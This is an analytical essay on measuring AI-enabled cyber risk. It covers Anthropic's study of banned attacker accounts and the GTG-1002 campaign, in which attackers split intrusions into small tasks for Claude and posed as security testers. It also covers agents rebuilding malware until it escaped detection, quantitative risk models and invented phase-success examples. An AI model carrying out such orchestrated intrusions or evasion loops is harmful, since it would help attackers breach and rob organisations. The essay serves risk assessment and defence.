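A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is 1 if their values lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no such tendency. The correlation between the number of techniques an account used and its risk score was 0.27. The risk score includes technical skill, so Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before comparing the two. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28.

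A straight-line relationship with the number of techniques explains between 7% and 8% of the variation in scores, which is the square of the correlation. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the account with more techniques in a randomly drawn pair would have the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relationship is almost certainly real within this sample of 832 accounts, but it is too weak for sorting individual attackers. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.27 runs from about 0.21 to 0.33.

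The least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation. That is plausible, but they have no comparable records from before attackers had AI.

The correlation of 0.28 may understate how much skill matters. Claude graded skill from the attackers' prompts and tool use, so an expert who types short, careless instructions may get a low grade. A beginner who asks for something difficult may get a high one, because one criterion was the expertise the work required. Such random errors usually push a correlation towards zero.

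The sample could have the same effect, because it includes only accounts that did enough to get banned and left enough evidence for a detailed analysis. Similarly, school grades predict university results less well among students at one selective university than they would among everyone who left school that year. The most skilled attackers may also be missing because they are the best at hiding from Anthropic.

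As another check, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score. The ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order. The check is limited, though, because skill is only one of four elements in a component worth 35 points. If the four count equally, skill is worth less than 9 points out of 100, and removing anything that small would leave most of the ranking intact.

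Comparing lateral movement as a strong marker with breadth as a weak one also needs care, because the evidence for the first is a difference between averages and the evidence for the second is a correlation. Guru and colleagues report that accounts with lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average than those without it. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, this would be a correlation of only about 0.17, lower than the one for breadth. Because 778 of the 832 accounts showed no lateral movement, it can't explain the differences among them. Lateral movement is a good reason to look harder at an account, but its absence doesn't show that an account is low-risk.

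### A riskier second half

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers with more sophisticated operations, although they say better detection may have contributed.

The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common ones stayed about the same. Looking for user accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%, a small shift towards later phases. If many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium risk, a small rise in the average score would have moved many of them across it.

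Claude also improved during the year. One component of the score is how far the model could enable the harm, so the same request could score higher with a stronger model. The higher score would reflect a real increase in danger, but not a change in what attackers do.

### GTG-1002

The highest-scoring attacker is the best evidence for the study's argument. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

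The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, and recorded what the copies found, so a campaign could continue over several days. They mostly used ordinary open-source security testing tools. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and each task looked legitimate by itself.

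| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Exploitation | Looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to an actual attack |
| Credential access and lateral movement | Collected passwords and keys and worked out where they gave access | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
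| Collection and exfiltration | Searched the data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take |

GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, but no one could have picked it out from the accounts' lists of techniques alone. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because it had an AI agent link the phases and carry them out with little human help. In the office intrusion, an AI without that role might only write a program for reading the file server, while an agent like GTG-1002's would find the server, look for another account when the receptionist's couldn't open it, and carry on. Records of the two cases could still list the same techniques.

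The score doesn't establish this explanation, though. An account needs full marks in every component to reach 100, and how an attacker uses the model counts mainly toward vulnerability, which is worth 35 points. GTG-1002 also needed 35 points for threat and 30 for impact, which is unsurprising for a state-sponsored group that broke into important targets. Students using the same scaffold to attack a practice network would have scored much lower.

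Using an agent isn't enough to make an attacker stand out either. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, and those that used only the chat window had risk scores statistically indistinguishable from those that used only agents. If autonomy matters, it must be because of what attackers build around the agent. The study describes this in detail for GTG-1002 but doesn't measure autonomy for all 832 accounts, so nobody can check whether autonomy predicts risk better than 0.27 or 0.28.

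### How autonomous was the campaign?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC in November 2025 that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Anthropic's report on the campaign contains none of the usual technical traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other companies could search for in their own records. MITRE's entry on the campaign relies on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent evidence for the claims.

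It is also unclear what the 80 to 90% is a share of. Anthropic bases the figure on the number and speed of requests and on patterns of activity. Counting actions would make almost any human contribution look tiny, because Claude made several requests per second at its busiest, but a single human decision about which ministry to attack may matter more than a thousand scans.

Anthropic can see only what happened in Claude. The attackers designed the scaffold, set up servers and chose targets at least partly elsewhere, and there are signs that they later handed over their access to other teams. Humans therefore probably did more than 10 to 20% of the work in the whole operation.

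Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Even an AI agent that needs supervision can let a small team do more. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one operator could supervise 24 to 30 such attacks at once. If people did 10 to 20% of the work by time, the number would fall to between four and nine, and checking for results Claude made up would lower it further. That is still several times what one person could do by hand. So the evidence supports the claim that AI did most of the hands-on work under human supervision, but not that an AI ran its own espionage campaign.

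### No entry for putting the pieces together

Orchestration means choosing the next step in an attack, passing results between phases and changing the plan when something fails. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that does this by itself. They want MITRE to add categories that span the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* catalogues GTG-1002 without them. Before the October 2026 edition, it had 26 entries. One records that the attackers obtained access to an AI system, just as another records that they obtained open-source tools. The introduction describes agents carrying out the operations with minimal human involvement, but none of the entries records this.

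The number of techniques also depends on who counts them. MITRE lists 26, while Anthropic found 30 for the same campaign. None of MITRE's 26 belongs to the lateral movement tactic, although MITRE's introduction mentions lateral movement. An analyst who relied only on the entries would therefore miss the phase that Guru and colleagues consider most informative.

ATT&CK exists to help defenders recognise what attackers do on a network, and orchestration arguably belongs in it because automation can leave traces there. No human works at several operations per second, so a defender who sees that speed knows that there may be only minutes to respond instead of days. One could still object that the catalogue has never had an entry for a well-led team of human hackers.

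MITRE has begun to fill the gap. ATLAS, its separate catalogue of threats involving AI systems, has an entry called "Deploy AI Agent". PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces the catalogue, describes this as launching an agent that may choose how to reach the attacker's goals. MITRE also added AI techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, four months after Anthropic's study, so the criticism may be partly out of date.

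A new entry would still record only that an attacker used an agent, so it would apply both to GTG-1002 and to a beginner whose agent gets stuck on the first machine. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to record how many phases the agent linked, how long it worked between human approvals and whether it recovered from failures. OCCULT's distinction between an AI that advises and one that acts would also be useful for describing real attacks.

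Attacker tiers have a similar gap. They are based on the assumption that people provide the organisational capacity, so no tier fits a small group whose software does the coordinating.

### The same method in smaller hands

GTG-1002 was state-backed, so its attacks can't show that orchestration makes weak attackers dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, provides better evidence. It reports that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that anyone can now download software that does much of what the group's scaffold did.

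In one case, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, broke into a software supplier. AI agents then did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, a single French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites. The activist took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing election campaigns, including some about people's political opinions.

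The activist would be near the bottom of RAND's scale by staff and money. Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. This is a stronger argument against inferring an attacker's tier from an attack than the 0.28 correlation, because it rests on what particular people did.

CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, is an overstatement. The activist attacked political parties, media and think tanks, and nothing suggests that he could have got into a well-defended military network. Some of the small actors also weren't beginners. Two members of a Chinese group that used Claude to look for unknown flaws were studying computing, and one of them had interned at a security company. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they show what is possible but not how often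 it happens.

The same report has rare evidence about evasion in real attacks, which most cyber ranges don't test. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did. The group therefore largely avoided the need to reuse its tools, and Lockheed Martin's case for the defender depends on attackers having that need. However, evading a security product is easier than evading a team that is looking for an intruder, and the report doesn't show how often the group evaded such a team.

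### Which conclusions survive

The argument against counting techniques holds up best. Whatever the details of the score, a count leaves out how often an attacker used a technique, whether it worked and whether it led to anything else. The phase pattern also holds for the attackers Anthropic caught and could analyse, but it may not hold for people who use other companies' models or who run open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can see them.

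Guru and colleagues have weaker evidence for playing down skill. Comparing a noisy grade by Claude with a score that Anthropic designed can't show that skilled attackers are hardly more dangerous than unskilled ones. The later cases do show that some attackers with few resources can now carry out operations that used to need a team.

Orchestration plausibly explains why GTG-1002 was so dangerous, but whether it makes attackers more dangerous in general is untested. A test would need to measure the autonomy of every account's system. It would also need a separate measure of harm, such as the number of confirmed intrusions, made by people who didn't know how autonomous each system was. Anthropic has much of the necessary data, but outsiders would need access to it too, because a company that grades its own customers' misuse with its own model can't provide an independent check.

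## Risk models that join attack steps to types of attacker

Neither a hacking test nor Anthropic's risk score measures how much extra damage AI causes. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), of the technology company Cisco, argue that researchers often present a high test score as direct evidence of risk, although ability is only one part of risk. They also want risk assessments to consider whether attackers would adopt the AI system and how much harm they would do with it. In December 2025, a larger group that included Swanda tried to quantify all these parts for nine kinds of attack.

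### Would attackers use it?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI system if it saves them money, lets them attack many more victims, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many people it turns into attackers.

Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 might have been expected to cause a surge of AI-written phishing emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall. It attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck.

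The counts don't settle the matter, since a better email can fool more people without anyone sending more. But testing how convincing the emails are may also measure the wrong thing. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers deliberately make their emails suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also applied their approach to chatbots that assist attackers. They wrote 100 neutrally worded technical questions based on ATT&CK techniques and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The chatbots answered at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate because this help sped up familiar techniques, saved attackers little money and didn't let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

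That judgement rests on reasoning about attackers, and none of the 100 questions covered initial access or lateral movement. It also applied only to chatbots. The researchers warned that the risk would rise considerably if tools that automate parts of an attack became freely available. By 2026, Anthropic had reported that anyone could download such tools.

One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test abilities broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to set priorities. This is a good answer for someone choosing a research project, but less convincing for a government, which may want early warnings even if most come to nothing.

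### Harm as a product of four numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, make a similar criticism of AI companies' danger thresholds. A company that adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold hasn't measured the risk, so it can't know how far the safeguards reduce it. They propose estimating the yearly damage from each kind of attack instead:

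> expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Each of the nine risk models starts with the attacker's tier, a level on RAND's scale, and combines it with a kind of attack and a target.

| Level | Attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data |
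| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized firms |
| OC3 | Denial of service | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Smaller firms |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity company |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A major electricity company |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | A large defence contractor |

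The attacker's tier affects all four numbers. For example, there are far fewer intelligence agencies than amateur phishers, but a successful attack by an agency may do the victim much more harm.

Murray and colleagues use attack phases to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds. They list the ATT&CK tactics that the attack can't do without, estimate how often an attacker of that tier gets through each one, and multiply these probabilities. An AI system's ability in a phase therefore matters only if it improves on the attacker's existing success rate. For a gang that succeeds at collection 90% of the time, perfect help with collection would raise expected harm by only 11%. If the same gang gets its code to run only 50% of the time, perfect help with execution would double expected harm. Bottlenecks in this model are phases that often fail, rather than phases that take a lot of resources,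 as in DeepMind's work.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

No data directly link an AI system's test score to, for example, a gang's chance of moving through a network. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts to estimate the link, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has about 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Its tasks have no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers had an AI model rank them in four ways, combined the results and asked a security expert to check part of the order.

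Each step had one benchmark, and the experts received five of its tasks, ranging from easy to hard. For initial access, they were in effect asked how often a gang that gets in 60% of the time without AI would get in with an AI that can solve a given task and every easier one.

The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine took part. For each question, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave their final estimates. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors on each of five tasks. A survey like this takes weeks or months.

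For this reason, the human experts worked on only one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step combines the estimates while preserving their uncertainty. The researchers turned each expert's answers into curves that show how likely the expert thinks each value is. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the same calculation 100,000 times. Each time, it picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplied the values as in the formula. This produced a range of possible damages, with likelier ones appearing more often. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the procedure for AI risks in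 general.

### Ransomware against a smaller firm

The human experts considered ransomware attacks by OC3 gangs on firms with 75 to 250 employees, which are somewhat larger than the architecture firm. A gang of about ten people gets in through a flaw in a web application or device, steals data, encrypts the firm's files and demands a ransom. The gang is an "affiliate", meaning that it gets its ransomware from a larger criminal group in return for a share of the ransom.

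Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs without AI by starting from about 700 affiliates. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attacked firms of this size, that 40% of the gangs attacking such firms both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the gangs doing both got in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten, with a range from 1 to 40.

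The risk model assumes that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. This figure is based on three estimates: 150 from the staff time available, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a gang needs a payment to stay motivated. The second and third estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the model's own figure is 6.4%. At that rate, they rise to about 550 and 625, both above the top of the range.

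The table shows the chance of success at each step. The last two columns contain the most common values from the simulation with simulated experts.

| Step | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With an AI that solves nearly every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Discovery | 85% | 81% | 81% |
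| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collection | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Command and control | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Multiplying the "without AI" column gives 6.4%. The researchers assumed that reconnaissance and resource development always succeed. They left out persistence and credential access, and counted evasion as part of the other steps.

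They estimated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment is $550,000, which works out to $165,000 per successful attack when victims who don't pay are included. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million per attack. If ten gangs each made 200 attempts a year and succeeded 6.4% of the time, they would carry out 128 successful attacks a year and cause about $102 million in damage.

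The effect of AI is harder to read from the table. The researchers didn't ask for new estimates where the chance of success was already at least 85%, so AI can't have caused the rise in exfiltration from 85% to 91%. That rise presumably comes from fitting curves to the estimates. Initial access rises by the same six points, from 60% to 66%, so that increase isn't good evidence of uplift either. Comparing the last two columns is safer, because they agree to within a percentage point on the four steps without new estimates.

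On that comparison, better AI helps most with initial access and privilege escalation, and hardly at all with lateral movement. The simulated experts reasoned that a well-segmented network stops any intruder, however skilled. The human experts disagreed widely about lateral movement. Some doubted that AI would outperform people who are already good at it, while others thought AI would help a great deal if it could replace hours of trial and error.

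The most common simulated total is $103 million a year with the AI of late 2025 and $196 million with an AI that solves nearly every task. The difference between the $103 million and the $102 million above does not measure the effect of AI, because the $102 million is a product of best guesses, and the most common result of a simulation can be very different from such a product. For instance, multiplying the late-2025 column gives an 11% chance of success, but the most common simulated chance is 1.6%.

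The uncertainty is also far larger than the difference between the two AI systems. With the AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated totals lie between $9 million and $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range.

### Results for the nine kinds of attack

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine risk models, and Murray and colleagues found significantly higher totals with an AI that solves nearly every task. None of the four factors drove the increase in every model, and AI didn't consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. The nine models differ in attack and target as well as tier, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tier. Modeling the same attack on the same target at several tiers would isolate it.

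In their summary, the researchers list execution, impact and initial access as the phases where AI helps most. In their detailed results, they also include lateral movement and privilege escalation, with large differences between risk models.

Two pairs of risk models test whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets. The researchers found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For sabotage, the number of attackers grew more for large electricity companies than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

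Expected harm fell for OC5 espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that 2025 AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but part of the fall comes from the method. A small chance of enormous losses raises an average considerably, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. The narrower ranges left out some of the enormous losses, which lowered the average even where AI made little difference. Murray and colleagues saw the same effect on individual factors in three other risk models, so it may have hidden some uplift there too.

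OC1 phishing had the largest estimated increase with the AI of late 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, in which Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw no sign that AI had led to more phishing. The simulated experts expected AI to help amateurs research victims and write personalized emails. That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the estimate reflects Claude's general beliefs about phishing more than any measured ability.

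### People and simulated experts disagree

For the ransomware model that had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Combined, these differences made the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' in some cases. If the human experts are right, the harm estimates from the eight risk models without human input may be much too low.

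The human estimates aren't a reliable standard, though. One expert's value with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the value without AI. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The human average also lies above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so it depends heavily on a few extreme outcomes. The five simulated experts agreed more closely, but they were all the same AI model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

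Murray and colleagues reply that there is no better source yet. An uplift trial can't test AI systems that don't exist, and the nuclear industry has long relied on structured expert estimates. They also argue that publishing exact numbers lets experts see where they disagree. They advise against using the numbers directly in decisions, but think they can help with comparisons, such as which risk to deal with first. However, the narrower ranges affected some risk models more than others, so even the comparisons need care.

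### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

Risk models need a benchmark result reduced to a single level of ability, which loses information. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from an agent based on OpenAI's o3, which had found five flaws. The researchers ranked the 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and the agent's five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the ranks summed to no more than 113, which gave the first 14 tasks. The estimates therefore describe an AI that solves the 14 easiest tasks, while the real agent solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

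The benchmarks are also a poor fit for some steps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for lateral movement. They used Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how strong a gang's encryption would be.

Their "state of the art" dates from October 2025. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have completed whole simulated attacks that no 2025 model had finished, so the table's last column is probably closer to today's best AI. The risk model can't distinguish between AI systems beyond that column, so one that only just solves every task gets the same estimate as one that is far better. Adding harder benchmarks would mean surveying the experts again. The limitation is serious because the researchers recommend their method partly for estimating the risks of future AI.

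### Steps that depend on each other

Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given that the attacker succeeded at the one before, rather than assuming that the steps are independent. Multiplying these probabilities is correct only if the experts' estimates account for that earlier success.

Suppose that half of all firms are weakly defended, so that each of nine attack steps succeeds 90% of the time, and that the other half are well defended, so that each step succeeds 50% of the time. The average chance per step is 70%, and multiplying nine such averages gives about 4%. But about 19% of attacks would succeed, nearly all of them against the weakly defended firms. An expert who recognizes that attacks that get through several steps are mostly against these firms would put the chance for later steps close to 90%. An expert who gives 70% for every step would lead the model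 to underestimate the risk almost fivefold.

Other simplifications remain. A step either succeeds or fails, so a clumsy break-in that leaves traces counts the same as a clean one. An attacker may move between machines many times, but the expert has to give one figure for all of those moves. Because evasion is part of the other steps, nobody can raise one number to see how much more harm would follow if AI became good at evading detection.

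### Defenders, safeguards and existing AI

The nine risk models leave out how defenders might respond to AI. In the ransomware example, if faster patching cut the chance of initial access from 60% to 45%, expected harm would fall by a quarter. Murray and colleagues justify the omission by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others can add defenders later. The first reason is stronger for a one-year forecast than for a longer one, because defenders who adopt AI slowly still reduce harm eventually.

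Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because people still get around safeguards. This is reasonable for open-weight models but less so for GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI limits who can use it for advanced cyber work. The researchers suggest that a future version of the model could multiply its estimates by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

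These risk models take as their baseline a world in which AI barely helps attackers. A company deciding whether to release an AI model, however, needs to know its marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines this as the risk the AI model adds to what is already within reach. The method can estimate marginal risk by comparing two levels of AI, as in the last two columns of the ransomware table, if both levels fall within the range of the benchmarks.

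### Checking the estimates against real attacks

Murray and colleagues compared their estimate of ransomware income without AI with known ransom payments. They estimate that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member. They think roughly 3,000 people work as affiliates, and if all of them earned that much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, puts the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

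The two figures are reasonably close, but comparing them checks only the total. Half as many attempts with twice the success rate would produce the same ransom total. Public data can't rule that out, because gangs rarely reveal their failures and firms can report only the attacks they detect.

The comparison also doesn't test the estimated effect of AI. To test that, someone would have to count successful attacks of one kind for several years and compare the growth with the prediction. A good estimate of current damage would help, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a new one for cybercrime worldwide alongside the nine risk models. Even with such data, the effect of AI would be hard to isolate, because losses can change sharply from year to year. In one survey the researchers used, average ransom payments halved between 2024 and 2025.

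## The same test results described in three ways

Two AI models can get the same skill label even if one is much more dangerous than the other, and which one is more dangerous can depend on who uses them and the target. In this section's invented example, a tester measures how often two models succeed at each of six phases of the office intrusion, on a network with a security team.

| Phase (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
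|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 90% | 65% |
| Initial access | 80% | 65% |
| Credential access | 80% | 65% |
| Lateral movement | 30% | 65% |
| Evasion | 20% | 65% |
| Exfiltration | 90% | 65% |
| Average | 65% | 65% |

Evasion here means that nobody notices the intruder during the whole attempt. A label based on average success would rate the models equal.

### One attack without help

Suppose that an attack needs all six phases and that they are independent. The chance of completing it is then the product of the six figures:

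> Model A: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 3.1%
>
> Model B: 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 7.5%

B completes the attack more than twice as often. For a given average, the product of the phases' success rates is highest when all the phases are equally likely to succeed, so the average makes a model with a few very weak phases look better than it is. To someone worried about AI systems that attack without human help, B is more dangerous, though it still fails more than nine times in ten.

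Long attacks require very high reliability at each step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an agent with a 99% success rate per step has a less than even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error, if each step succeeds or fails independently. On the same assumption, Claude Mythos Preview's three complete attacks in ten attempts on AISI's 32-step range would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step.

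### Adding a skilled criminal

Now suppose a skilled criminal does the lateral movement and evasion himself and never fails at either. 52% of attacks succeed when A does the other four phases, compared with 18% when B does. A's success rate is now almost three times B's because the criminal has taken over the two phases A was bad at.

Even if he handles only evasion, A completes 16% of attacks and B 12%. A cyber range without defenders has the same effect, so a tester using one would conclude that A is the better attacker, while a tester with a monitored network would conclude that B is. RAND recommends tests with active defenders for another reason, which is that models may soon solve everything in undefended ranges. It warns that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive.

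A skilled user can also help a model by supplying information. *RangeFactory* (2026), which tests models on 1,148 simulated networks, gave the models three levels of information about the task. Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the attacks with the least information and 55.7% with the most. No human attackers took part, but someone who already knows the target could give a model similar information.

Uplift depends on how often the criminal would succeed without AI, so the 52% alone does not measure it. If he succeeds at each of the other four phases 40% of the time without AI, he completes 2.6% of attacks, and A makes him about twenty times as successful. If he succeeds at each 90% of the time, he completes 66% alone, so leaving those phases to A would lower his success rate, though he might still do so to save time.

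### Twenty tries

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 tries, that chance is 47% for A working alone and 79% for B.

Repeated tries can therefore replace skill. Ten tries by B alone have a 54% chance of at least one success, slightly higher than the chance of success for one attack by A and the skilled criminal together.

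Criminals who attack many targets care more about how many victims they get than who the victims are. If they attacked 1,000 similar firms once each, they could expect about 31 successes with A and 75 with B. The skilled criminal would succeed far more often per attack with A, but he has to do part of each attack himself. If he had time for only 50 attacks, he could expect 26 successes. A is therefore more dangerous than B to a firm he has singled out, but less dangerous to the many small firms that nobody has singled out.

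### When failures share a cause

A model may fail at several phases for the same reason, for example because it lost track of its plan. A complete attack can then be more likely than the product of the phase scores suggests. If B's failures in all six phases always occurred in the same attempts, B would complete the attack in the other 65%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, sets out the limits. The chance of completing a chain can't be higher than the chance of success at its weakest phase, so A can't exceed 20% or B 65%. If the failures were instead spread over different attempts, both models could fail every time. Testers can't tell from the phase scores alone where a model lies between these limits, so they have to run complete attacks.

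An early error can also make later ones more likely. Wang and colleagues cite a programming agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of the gap may be because failed edits are more common in hard tasks. In their own study of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, 72% of the runs contained evidence of the error before the final failure. In most of those runs, no agent acted on it. Because they studied only failed runs, they couldn't measure how often agents recover.

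Test results for software tasks also don't fit the assumption that every step carries the same independent risk of failure. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculated that, on this assumption, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For GPT-5.2, a third would be about two hours, but the measured length was 55 minutes. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the same pattern could appear because some tasks are harder than others, and that only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations.

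Extra tries help less when failures share a cause. If a model fails because it has never learned to handle the firm's login system, it will probably fail on the next try too. Safety engineers measure this with the beta factor, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) defines as the fraction of a component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group (here, the 20 tries).

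| Share of failures that would affect all 20 tries | Model A, at least one success | Model B, at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 79% |
| Half | 37% | 51% |
| Nine tenths | 13% | 17% |

B fails on 92.5% of tries. If half of those failures come from shared causes, all 20 tries fail together 46% of the time. In the other 54%, each try has a 14% chance of success, so at least one of the 20 nearly always succeeds. Overall, B has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. As the share of failures from shared causes grows, B's advantage almost disappears.

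There is some evidence that copies of a model tend to fail in the same cases. In 18,000 tests in which one AI agent handed its work to another, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of the same model both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. The tests weren't about hacking, and the second copy received the first one's work, so separate attempts at an attack may fail together less often. Using a different model as the second agent reduced the overlap, which suggests that attackers could gain more from extra attempts by switching models.

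*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar effect with mathematics problems and with prompts meant to get around safeguards. On any single problem, the chance of at least one success rose quickly with more tries. The average over all problems rose much more slowly because the models had almost no chance on some. Twenty tries at one firm and one try at each of 20 firms can therefore have very different results, even with the same average success rate.

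### Another way to the documents

The simple product also assumes that there is only one way to the goal. Suppose the intruder can trick a project manager into sending the documents instead of moving through the network to the file server, and that this works half the time with either model. When an attacker can try two independent routes, Murray and colleagues add the routes' probabilities of success and subtract their product. A's chance of getting past this point rises from 30% to 65%, and B's from 65% to 82.5%.

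A now completes 6.7% of attacks instead of 3.1%, while B's figure rises only from 7.5% to 9.6%. A model gains most from an alternative to its worst phase. If the intruder could try only one of the two routes, she would choose the trick with A, for a 5.2% chance of success, and lateral movement with B, leaving its chance at 7.5%.

Defenders may not know which detours exist. AISI reports that a frontier model, using less than £150 of tokens, found a five-step route by which an ordinary user of a computer system could reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

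### Getting caught

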